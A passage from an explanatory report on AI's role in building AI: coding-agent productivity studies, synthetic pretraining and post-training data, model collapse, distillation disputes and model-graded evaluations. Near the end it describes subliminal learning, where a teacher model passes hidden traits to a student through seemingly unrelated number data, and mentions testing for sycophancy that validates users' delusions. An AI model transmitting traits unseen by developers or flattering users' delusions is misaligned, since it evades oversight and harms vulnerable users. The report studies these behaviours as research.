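Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed output as far as releases, the numbered versions of a program that developers publish. They studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, using their public activity and Microsoft's internal records of who used its Copilot tools. They paired each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active on the same date one year earlier. Pairing people within the same year would have been less reliable, because many developers who seem not to use AI use it privately.

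The table gives the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Supervised agents work alongside the developer in real time. The last column adds the effects of code completion, supervised agents and agents that work alone.

| Output | Code completion | Supervised agents | All tools together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | about +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | about +290% |
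| Commits | +36% | +109% | about +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | about +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | about +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | about +30% |

Using supervised agents was associated with 8.4 times as many lines of code and 65% more pull requests. Anthropic's own figures are eight times as many lines and 67% more pull requests. The match is partly luck, since Anthropic's two figures probably come from different months, but it suggests that the gap between Anthropic's increases in lines and pull requests is not unusual.

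The comparison most often quoted from this study, 180% more coding activity against 30% more releases, slightly exaggerates the gap. The 180% includes commits by agents that work alone, but those agents can't publish releases, so the study assigns them no effect on releases. Without them, the gap is still large, at about 140% against 30%. The releases figure is also uncertain. It covers only developers who had published releases before adopting the tools, and it varies from 29% for Claude Code to almost nothing for the other two supervised agents.

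The average also gives a lot of weight to people who rarely code. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter, who averaged about 21 commits a week. Engineers at an AI company are probably more like the most active group.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage below with human effort, such as review. If the stage below produces A times as much while human effort stays the same, the next stage produces G times as much:

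G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how heavily a stage depends on the output of the stage below it. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more code can make up for less human effort, such as review. When σ is near zero, the stage needs code and human effort in fixed proportions. At σ = 0.5 the formula becomes 1 / ((1 − θ) + θ/A), which is Amdahl's law with θ in place of p and A in place of s.

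The researchers fitted the model to code completion and got θ ≈ 0.75 and σ ≈ 0.25, so ρ = −3. Code completion multiplied lines of code by 3.28. The formula gives G = (0.75 × 3.28⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3) = 1.54, so it predicts a 54% rise in files, and the measured rise was 51%. Applying the formula four more times, each time to the previous result, predicts a rise of about 9% in releases, and the measured rise was 10%. Even with unlimited code, G can't exceed 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59. Under Amdahl's law with the same θ, the limit would be 4.

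The model's good fit is limited evidence for it, because the researchers chose two parameters to match five numbers. They call the model highly stylised. It also assumes that human effort stays fixed at every later stage, whereas engineers who type less can spend the time reviewing. With agents, files, commits and pull requests all rose well above the model's forecast, probably because agents also help to assemble and describe changes. If agents keep taking over later stages, the gap between code and releases could narrow. Companies can also help to narrow it. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports that Demirer advises making teams smaller and moving resources to the end of the process.

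These numbers don't transfer directly to a frontier developer, whose finished work is a better model. The study covers only public repositories, and nearly all training code is internal. At Anthropic, the nearest equivalent to releases may be how fast its models improve on benchmarks. METR puts that pace at 1.9 times the earlier rate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That is also far below eight, though the pace of improvement depends on much more than code.

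### Work that nobody would have done

Some of the new code does jobs that people would never have started without AI. Anthropic mentions exploratory tools and long-postponed cleanup, such as the 800 fixes of April 2026. All these merged lines count towards the eightfold figure, but whether they should count towards productivity depends on how valuable the work is.

The fixes were presumably worth more to the company than the cost of running and supervising Claude, but less than the four years of an engineer's time they would otherwise have taken. That range is wide because Claude is very cheap to use.

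For example, an engineer with 20 working days in a month does 10 tasks of two days each. With AI, each task takes half a day, so the engineer does 40. If value is measured in days of work without AI, the original 10 tasks are worth 20 days. The other 30 were not important enough to do before, so each is worth at most two days, and at least the half day it now takes if the engineer chose sensibly. The month's work is then worth between 20 + 15 = 35 days and 20 + 60 = 80 days. Productivity has risen by a factor of between 1.75 and 4, although the engineer finished four times as many tasks.

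App stores provide some evidence of where new work falls in such a range. Demirer and colleagues found that new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. The total ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, while the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. The extra apps have added little so far, perhaps because they are poor or because users aren't finding them.

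Internal work could be worth more than this, because a company's engineers know which faults annoy them. Organisations also put off useful work because it is tedious or nobody's job, so leaving it undone is weak evidence that it had little value. On the other hand, the lower limit of half a day assumes that the engineer who requests a change spends all the time it takes. With agents, a colleague often spends some of that time reviewing and maintaining the change.

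## AI-written text in pretraining data

Developers also use models to write some of the text used to pretrain the next model. This share should be easier to measure than the share of code, because developers know how much training text they generate. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their shares. The available figures come from open models.

### Four ways models shape the text

Developers can have a model write new documents, but a model tends to write much the same passage each time it gets the same request. They therefore start each request from a different seed, such as a topic or an existing document. Microsoft researchers used 20,000 topics to generate about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like text, which was meant to teach the small model phi-1.5 common sense and general knowledge (*Textbooks Are All You Need II*, 2023). *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*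 (2025) used web pages as seeds for textbook chapters that averaged about 450 tokens and often included exercises.

Benchmark questions can also serve as seeds for synthetic data. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia's account of one of its open models, describes generating questions and answers from the practice portions of many public benchmarks, leaving out the portions reserved for testing. In a trial that continued a model's pretraining for 100 billion tokens, adding this data raised the score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9. The average mathematics score rose only from 87.6 to 87.9. Nvidia designed the data to match the format and difficulty of the benchmarks, so some of the GPQA gain may come from familiarity with that kind of question.

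In rephrasing, a model puts the content of an existing web page into new words, for example as a cleaner article or as questions and answers. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to rewrite pages of medium-high quality from 110 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. With five rewriting prompts, this produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. Models also translate existing documents. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes translating English documents into twelve Indic languages, with people reviewing only a sample.

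Developers also use classifier models to score human-written pages for quality, and they discard the pages with low scores. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the Korean company SKT also scores text for difficulty so that it can take difficulty into account when ordering the training material. Mistakes at this stage are easy to miss. Nvidia discovered only after training had begun that its classifiers were giving high scores to some uninformative translated documents, such as advertisements and everyday conversations.

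Finally, a developer that collects web pages picks up AI-written ones without intending to.

Whether each of these counts as synthetic data depends on the definition. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. For that summary, the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) treats data as synthetic if the company, or someone working for it, created the data to train a model directly on another model's outputs. It excludes the use of AI to clean or enrich data.

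| Method | Who wrote the words | Synthetic under the EU template? |
|---|---|---|
| Generating text from seeds | A model | Yes |
| Rephrasing or translating pages | A model, using a person's content | Probably |
| Filtering or scoring web text | A person | No |
| Collecting AI-written web pages | A model that someone else was using | No, it counts as web data |

Rephrasing is the least clear case. The new model trains directly on another model's output, but a developer could argue that rewriting a page enriches it. The template's examples of enrichment, such as adding text descriptions to images, don't make clear whether rephrasing counts.

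### Shares disclosed for open models

Microsoft trained phi-1.5 on about 27 billion tokens, all synthetic except for 6 billion tokens of filtered code. The AI-written share was therefore about 78% (21 ÷ 27).

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) puts synthetic text at 40% of the training tokens for Phi-4, a larger Microsoft model from December 2024. Another 15% were rewritten web pages, and 20% were code, some of it synthetic. Including the rewritten pages and synthetic code brings the share to between 55% and 75%.

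Repetition also affects the figure. Phi-4 was trained almost 14 times on its synthetic set of about 290 billion unique tokens, but little more than once on its filtered web set of about 1.3 trillion. Synthetic text makes up 57% of the combined synthetic, rewritten and filtered web text if repeats are counted, and 15% if they are not.

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that the American company Arcee trained on 17 trillion tokens, sampled proportionally from a mix of 20 trillion. DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages. If all the generated text went into the mix, the synthetic share was about 40%. Phi-4's headline figure is also 40%, but it excludes rephrased text, which makes up most of Trinity's synthetic text. The rephrasing method builds on *BeyondWeb*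 (2025), whose comparisons also used 40% synthetic text.

A table of individual datasets is more useful than a single percentage because readers can decide for themselves which data to count as AI-written. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists each dataset's size, the number of times it was used in training and its percentage of the mix. Six of Nvidia's synthetic code datasets make up about 5% of the roughly 23 trillion tokens. The full synthetic share is probably higher, since another 4.1% of the mix consists of Nvidia's worked mathematics examples, which models may have written.

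Other developers rely on Nvidia's datasets even more. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that about 70% of the Korean model's 12.5 trillion tokens came from Nvidia's public releases. Those releases include filtered human writing, so not all of that 70% is synthetic, but Nvidia's choices about what to generate still affect models it did not build. Developers also use AI to generate coding data for pretraining. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding model-written code reviews, explanations and translations between programming languages to human-written code, and finds that these additions help smaller models most.

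The highest share is 100%, in SYNTH, a training set for small models introduced in *It's All Training* (2026). Models trained on SYNTH scored highest for their size on FActScore, a test of factual accuracy, with 10 to 140 times fewer training tokens than their competitors. When asked about subjects outside the seed texts used to generate SYNTH, one of these models declined to answer in 67% of cases, against 7% for a comparable model trained on web text. Whether training only on AI-written text would work for a frontier model is an open question. SYNTH still depends on human writing, because its creators favour seeds from open sources such as Wikipedia.

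| Model | Date | Synthetic share | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | September 2023 | 78% | Everything except filtered code |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 40% | Generated text, without rewritten pages or synthetic code |
| Trinity Large | February 2026 | About 40% | Generated and rephrased text, if all of it entered the mix |
| German and English model | July 2026 | At least 5% | Six datasets of synthetic code |
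| SYNTH models | September 2026 | 100% | Everything |

Some reported shares are settings rather than measurements. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, Nvidia allocated 10% of a 100-billion-token run to Indic text, synthetic and natural combined, and cautions that this is a sampling allocation, not a count. In separate 200-billion-token tests of data mixtures for Lightning, the companion model, raising the Indic share above 10% continued to improve results, but each increase helped less.

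### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose

All three companies acknowledge that they train on synthetic data. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 lists it alongside public web data and private datasets. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* mentions it in one sentence. Neither passage gives an amount.

The EU summaries contain more detail. In the template, companies report whether they created synthetic data, whether it was text, images, audio or video, and which models generated it. They do not have to give the exact mix of sources, and they report the total amount of text only in three broad bands, the highest being more than 10 trillion tokens. The answers also cover all stages of training together. A company that answers "yes" could have used synthetic data for 1% of its training text or for 90%, or only in post-training,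 where models also learn from AI-written examples and feedback.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the model's training text in the highest band and lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated its synthetic data. OpenAI also used specialised internal models and other companies' models, particularly for subjects, languages and tasks where training data is scarce. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much its earlier models contributed.

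Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, gives the same size band. It describes the models that generated the data only by type and says that some were Anthropic models not on the market. The types include speech-to-text models, which raise another counting problem because a transcript is a model's output but contains a person's words. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists Gemini 3 models as the main generators. Presumably earlier members of the family generated data for later ones.

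None of these three summaries gives a synthetic share.

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, graded the Claude Opus 5 summary C for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) assessment found no list of the models that generated the synthetic data. The lab's wider survey, *GPAI Training Transparency*, found 80 summaries but none for 46 other models that the lab believes need one. The best grades went to small open developers such as Pleias, one of whose models was trained on SYNTH.

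Large companies were also slow to publish. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that they had found no summaries from leading developers. The Commission gained enforcement powers in August and can fine a company up to 3% of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 29 August it sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Even full compliance would not reveal how much training data is synthetic, since the template doesn't require companies to report it.

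### AI-written pages on the open web

OpenAI and Anthropic both list Common Crawl among their sources, so the share of AI-written pages in that archive gives some idea of how much AI text developers collect by accident. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026 through a detector. It flagged 10% of them as written or substantially edited by AI, and more than a third of those published since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

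In 2021, before ChatGPT, the detector flagged about 1% of pages with .com addresses, though people probably wrote nearly all of the flagged pages. Taking 1% as the false alarm rate, and assuming the detector catches every AI-written page, the correction formula for code classifiers gives a true share of (0.10 − 0.01) ÷ (1 − 0.01), or 9%, so false alarms explain little of the 10%. If the detector catches only 80% of AI-written pages, the true share is about 11%.

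Studies of new material give higher figures. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that the company Graphite analyzed 65,000 web addresses and found that AI-written articles briefly outnumbered human-written ones in November 2024, and that the two have stayed roughly level since. *35 Percent of the Web is AI generated Now, Stanford-Imperial Study Finds* (Mahasenan, 2026) reports 35% for newly published websites. These figures are compatible with 10% for a whole crawl, because much of a crawl consists of older pages.

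A developer's training data could contain a smaller share of AI-written text than the latest crawl, because it may include older pages. OpenAI's web collection began around March 2013, and Nvidia's Common Crawl snapshots go back to the same year, long before chatbots. Quality filters may lower the share by removing AI-written spam, but they may also raise it by favouring fluent AI prose over clumsy human writing. The share of pages can differ from the share of tokens, because pages vary in length. Pew Research Center, which published the 10% figure, cautions that pages behind paywalls or logins are probably underrepresented in its samples.

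### Model collapse

Errors can build up when each generation of models learns from the output of the previous one. Shumailov and colleagues named this model collapse in 2023 and published their findings in *Nature* in 2024. According to *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), the original finding was that models inevitably degrade when developers repeatedly train them on synthetic data alone.

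A toy case shows why. Let a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with variance σ² stand for human writing. The first "model" is a bell curve fitted to n numbers drawn from it. Every later model is a bell curve fitted to n numbers drawn from the previous model. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the n numbers from their own mean. Because that mean comes from the same numbers, it sits slightly closer to them than the true centre does, so on average each fit is a little too narrow. The expected variance shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/n each time, and after G generations

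expected variance = (1 − 1/n)^G × σ²

With n = 100, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500. Rare values disappear first. In the original distribution, about one number in 22 lies more than two standard deviations from the centre. After 100 generations, only about one in 1,000 lies that far from the new centre. The centre also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation over 100 generations. In language, the rare values might be unusual subjects or minority dialects.

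In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained each generation on the original data plus all the synthetic data so far, instead of only the latest synthetic data, and found that collapse no longer occurred. In the toy case, when the pool holds k batches of n numbers, the newest batch is only one part in k, and the expected variance is multiplied by 1 − 1/(nk²) instead of 1 − 1/n. The total loss stays limited because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. With n = 100, about 98% of the variance remains after 100 generations, even though only 1% of the pool is original data by then.

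*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that models trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data generally do worse than models trained on the same amount of purely real data, unless the synthetic fraction shrinks towards zero. The harm is greater for larger models when the synthetic data differs significantly from the real data.

Both results can be true. In the toy case, suppose the expected squared error in the centre is 1 unit after fitting the original batch. Adding 99 synthetic batches raises it to about 1.6 units, and adding more would never raise it above about 1.64. If all 100 batches were real, the error would be 0.01 units. Keeping the original data stops the error from growing without limit, but the model's own samples add no information about the original distribution.

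Part of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites eight definitions. Under the strictest, any increase in error over training on real data alone counts as collapse, so the accumulating pool collapses too, though it does not under a definition that requires error to grow without limit. Other definitions are based on the loss of rare cases or the appearance of invented ones. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) notes that when data accumulates, error can stay bounded even as the proportion of real data falls towards zero.

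Developers' methods differ from the toy case in ways that should help. They keep old data, as Nvidia does with web pages from 2013, so their data accumulates. They also start from human-written seeds, filter the results and often use a generator that is stronger than the model they are training, so the synthetic text can add information that the new model would not have produced. Nvidia's gain on GPQA is consistent with this. But developers mostly judge synthetic data by benchmark scores, and scores on common subjects could keep rising while a model gradually lost knowledge of rare ones.

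## AI-written examples, feedback and practice tasks in post-training

Among developers that publish figures, models generate a much larger share of post-training data than of pretraining data. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) reports that over 98% of the data for supervised and preference fine-tuning of one Nvidia model was synthetic. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, and in preference fine-tuning, it learns to favour the better of two answers. Nvidia used only about 20,000 human-annotated items. Half of them went to supervised fine-tuning, where they made up about 1% of roughly one million examples.

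### Example answers and distillation

Each example in supervised fine-tuning consists of a prompt and an answer. Some of Nvidia's prompts were questions that real people had asked chatbots. But Nvidia calculated the loss only on the assistant's side of each conversation, so the model learned to imitate the answers, and other models had written nearly all of those.

Models also wrote many of the prompts. A model listed topics, wrote a question about each, and then added detail, because its first versions were usually very short. To produce conversations, a model alternated between the roles of user and assistant for three turns. Nvidia gave the simulated user a personality and deleted its thank-yous so that it sounded more like a real user. The model-written questions still seemed easier than real ones, based on the scores that a reward model (a model trained to rate answers) gave to the replies.

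Distillation means training a model on the output of another, usually stronger, model. The trained model can end up better than the one that produced its data. Nvidia, for example, generated its first round of training data with Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral. The model Nvidia trained on this data outperformed Mixtral because it started from a better pretrained model, and Nvidia then used it to generate the second round.

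A teacher can pass on its probabilities as well as its text. Text shows the student only which token the teacher chose, while the probabilities show how likely the alternatives were. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes using this method on 1 trillion tokens before post-training, with a larger Nemotron model as the teacher. For Lightning, the quantity to minimise at each position was

0.9 × Σ p_T(x) log[p_T(x) / p_S(x)] − 0.1 × log p_S(x*)

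Here p_T and p_S are the probabilities from the teacher and the student, and x* is the token that came next in the text. The sum runs over the teacher's 128 most likely tokens, plus one combined entry for all the others, and is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The teacher gets 90% of the weight even if a person wrote all the text, so a count of AI-written tokens would miss its influence.

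Near the end of post-training, Nvidia had Super write its own answers while specialist teacher models scored each token. The training signal was log p_T − log p_S, where p_T and p_S are the probabilities that the teacher and Super gave the token. If Super gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gave it 0.6, the signal was about +1.1, and training made the token more likely. If the teacher gave it 0.02, the signal was about −2.3, and training made the token less likely.

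### Where Olmo 3's example answers came from

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its models with their training data, gives an unusually full breakdown. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists the datasets behind the 2.25 million examples for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and explains who or what wrote the answers. Adding up the datasets by author gives these totals.

| Source of the answers | Main subjects | Examples | Share |
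|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, from Alibaba | Mathematics, science, code, precise instructions | 1,764,092 | 78.3% |
| R1, from DeepSeek | Chat, safety, languages other than English | 271,209 | 12.0% |
| Two existing datasets, probably AI-written | Code, mathematics | 218,325 | 9.7% |
| Prompts about Olmo's identity | Who made the model | 290 | 0.01% |

At least 90% of the answers came from two Chinese companies' models. The institute often kept several answers to the same question, so there are far fewer distinct questions than examples. The largest mathematics dataset has about 753,000 examples, but only about 47,000 distinct questions if each appears 16 times, as in the collection that the institute drew on.

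Other researchers reuse the institute's data, as developers reuse Nvidia's. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained its models on 2.1 million examples and 150,000 preference pairs, following the recipe for a sister model, Olmo 3 Instruct.

### Feedback from models

Feedback originally came from crowdworkers, who compared two answers to the same prompt. Developers trained a preference model to predict their choices, then used its scores for reinforcement learning, so the human feedback reached the new model through another model. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) also used a model to make some of the comparisons.

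Researchers at Anthropic began with a model trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. In one example, a user wanted to break into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommended an app. The researchers asked the model to criticise its answer, and it wrote that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. They then asked it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advised against the idea. The model criticised and revised its answer four times for each prompt, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers.

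In the next stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a feedback model judged which was less harmful according to one of the principles. The researchers used the feedback model's probabilities for the two answers as the label, scaled to add up to 100%. If it gave answer A a probability of 0.3 and answer B 0.1, the label was 75% for A and 25% for B. They trained a preference model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning. The feedback model made all the comparisons about harm, which were 57% of the total.

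Crowdworkers rated the resulting model as considerably more harmless than models trained on human feedback, and only slightly less helpful. Part of this gain may come from the instructions, which told crowdworkers to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, whereas the human feedback used for the older model had rewarded evasiveness. Too much training also had side effects, including stock phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in most replies to hostile prompts. People still decided what counted as harm, but did so by writing 16 principles, which Bai and colleagues admit they chose in a fairly ad hoc way.

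Small amounts of human feedback can still matter. For Nemotron-4, Nvidia trained a reward model on 10,000 human-rated examples and used it to rank a much larger set of answers. On pairs that were hard to tell apart, the reward model picked the better answer 87% of the time, compared with 54% for a general-purpose model used as a judge (guessing would give 50%). Nvidia showed the judge each pair in both orders to keep the order from affecting its choice.

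The Allen Institute trained Olmo 3's reasoning model on 200,000 preference pairs without using a judge to label them. For each prompt, it generated one answer with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and one with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, and labelled the larger model's answer as better. Some of these labels must be wrong, but training on the pairs still improved Olmo 3. Fine-tuning on the larger model's answers alone had made it worse, which suggests that Olmo 3 had little left to learn by imitating them.

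### Practice tasks built by models

A task for reinforcement learning needs a prompt, an environment (the files and tools the model can use) and a way to score the attempt. A model can make any of these. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports where the prompts and environments came from for 85,267 tasks.

| Type of task | Number | Environment | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real | Synthetic |
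| Repairing software | 24,667 | Real | Extracted from existing sources |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real | Extracted from existing sources |
| Using other tools | 4,417 | Synthetic | Synthetic |

By this classification, models wrote the prompts for 64% of the tasks but built only 5% of the environments. The 5% figure understates their role. The software repairs count as real because the bug reports, fixes and tests came from GitHub, but a DeepSeek-V3.2 agent installed the packages and got the tests running. DeepSeek accepted an environment only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no test that had passed before.

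For the search tasks, one agent looked up an obscure subject and wrote a question with an answer. Several other agents attempted the question, and another checked all the answers. DeepSeek kept the question only if the original answer was correct and every attempt was wrong. This selects for hard questions, but it relies on the checking agent to recognize faulty ones.

For the 4,417 tasks with synthetic environments, an agent collected data, wrote tools for searching it, and then wrote a simple task with programs to solve and check it. Once the solution passed the check, the agent made the task harder. In one example, a user wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating any hotel or restaurant, and the second day's spending limits depend on the price of the hotel. Finding a valid plan is hard, but a program can check one easily. DeepSeek discarded tasks that its model failed in all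 100 attempts. This removed impossible tasks, along with any possible ones that were beyond the model's current ability.

DeepSeek-V3.2 improved on tool-use benchmarks whose environments it had not trained in. But it trained on both synthetic and human-written tasks, so the synthetic tasks may not explain all of the improvement. *QUEST* (2026) offers a stronger test because its research agents trained on entirely synthetic tasks. Across eight benchmarks, its largest agent beat other recent open agents overall and approached or surpassed closed systems.

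Other developers use tasks written by both models and people. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, Nvidia had a model write analysts' questions about American companies' financial filings, and also used 2,847 programming problems from past Olympiad-level competitions. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports further gains from training the finished model on tasks built by experts. Its score on SWE-bench Pro V2, a software benchmark, rose from 86.9% to 92.1%. On AutomationBench, whose tasks involve email, Slack messages and spreadsheets, the share of tasks in which it opened neither the inbox nor Slack fell from 74.3% to 41.2%. These results don't show that expert-built tasks work better than an equal number of AI-made ones.

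### One model, several shares

The share made by AI depends on which part of post-training is counted.

| Model | What is counted | AI-made share |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI model, 2022 | Comparisons of two answers | 57% |
| Constitutional AI model, 2022 | Prompts for reinforcement learning | 86% |
| Nemotron-4, 2024 | Fine-tuning data | Over 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 2025 | Prompts for agent tasks | 64% |
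| DeepSeek-V3.2, 2025 | Environments for agent tasks | 5% |
| Olmo 3 reasoning model, 2025 | Example answers | At least 90% |
| Olmo 3 reasoning model, 2025 | Answers in preference pairs | 100% |

As with web pages, the AI-written share of examples can differ from the AI-written share of tokens. If a dataset has 90 AI-written mathematics solutions of 10,000 tokens each and 10 human-written chat replies of 200 tokens each, models wrote 90% of the examples but 99.8% of the tokens. If the chat replies were longer than the solutions, the AI-written share of tokens would be below 90%.

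In reinforcement learning, the model in training writes every token it learns from, so the AI-written share of tokens is 100% even if people made all the tasks and tests. The source of the reward is more informative. One of the specialist teachers for Nemotron 3.5 Super trained on batches of 90% science, 5% mathematics and 5% programming. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the science and mathematics answers and tests checked the programs, so a model scored the answers to 95% of the prompts. But a judge has less room for opinion when checking an answer against a reference than when choosing between two chat replies, so equal shares of AI-made rewards can represent very different amounts of AI influence.

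### Other companies' models and the dispute over distillation

Many of the models that did this work belonged to other companies. Besides answers from Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models, Olmo 3 used tests written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to filter some of its code. Nvidia used a judge from DeepSeek and, when training another specialist teacher, compared that teacher's replies with those of Google's Gemma 4. DeepSeek-V3.2 comes closer to recursive self-improvement because it built tasks and environments for its own training.

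Tracing the influence further back is harder, because each model that generates data may have been trained partly on synthetic data. The EU's template for training summaries covers one step back. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) checks whether a company that used an unreleased model to generate data has described that model's training data, where known and necessary.

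Companies also disagree about who may use whose models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms. It attributes over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model by having it grade answers against rubrics, and also asked it to write out the reasoning behind finished responses. It adds that such campaigns can generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning.

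The number of exchanges doesn't show how much of each company's training data came from Claude, because a company could discard most of what it collects. If every exchange became one training example, DeepSeek's 150,000 would equal about 7% of Olmo 3's example set, and MiniMax's 13 million would be nearly six times the size of that set.

Anthropic bases its attribution on internet addresses, account metadata and tips from industry partners, and says it traced some accounts to specific researchers. It has not published the records, so outsiders can't check them. Anthropic also competes with the three companies and presents the case as an argument for controls on chip exports. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint to a US House committee, saying that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect model outputs.

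Fortune (2026) raises the question of where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation widely used and legitimate, and says frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. The disputed distillation uses the same training method, so the dispute is about permission and access.

Similar behaviour is weak independent evidence that one model was trained on another's outputs. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) compared how models use tools. On tasks that both models in a pair solved, one similarity score was 0.66 for Moonshot's Kimi-K2 and Claude, and 0.20 for GPT-5 and Claude. Kimi-K2 and Claude also both favoured exclamations such as "Perfect!" and checked customers' email addresses when the task did not require it. But on tasks that both models failed, Kimi-K2 was slightly closer to GPT-5 than to Claude by the same score. Similar training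 tasks or Claude's text on the public web could also produce a resemblance.

### What passes from the generating model to the trained one

Some unwanted traits are visible in the text, so developers can filter them out. The Allen Institute removed answers that mentioned other developers, along with reasoning that reflected Chinese political values. Subliminal learning is a more worrying possibility because the trait passes through data that appears unrelated to it.

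*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original subliminal learning experiment, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. The researchers told a teacher model to love cats and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They deleted any output containing anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tuned a student model on the rest without showing it the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a small Qwen model.

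*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) treats this as evidence that models generating training data could pass on their values without developers noticing. Nief and colleagues reproduced the effect with more animals than the original study, but they found it fragile. They mostly used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original model and trains a small addition to it. For each table of the model's internal numbers, W₀, the new version is

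W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

where B and A are small tables that training adjusts, α controls the size of the change, and the rank r limits how complex it can be. The effect was strongest at medium ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model.

It also depended on the instructions that accompanied the data. In one test, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning at rank 32 on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the test included Qwen's usual opening instruction, which had also accompanied the training data. Without that instruction, the figure was 12.9%. When Nief and colleagues switched off the addition only at the word "Qwen", most of the effect disappeared.

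These results make it less likely that traits pass unnoticed in large post-training runs, where developers often train the whole model, but they don't rule it out. The experiments used small open models and harmless preferences. Nief and colleagues could not explain the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Developers also use LoRA for serious work. For example, the training on expert-built tasks that improved Nemotron 3.5 Super used LoRA at rank 32, the rank at which the wolf preference was strongest in that test.

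## Evaluations written and graded by models

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic evaluated several snapshots (versions saved at different points in training) and repeated the agent tasks on each one. Such testing can produce thousands of transcripts of tens of thousands of tokens each, which is more than people can read, so developers have models do some of the writing, role-playing and grading.

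### One test from start to finish

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool from Anthropic that gives all of this work to models. One of its tests measures delusional sycophancy, in which a chatbot validates a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs and makes them worse. The researchers wrote a definition of the behaviour and supplied two real conversations as examples, and Claude Opus 4.1 did the rest.

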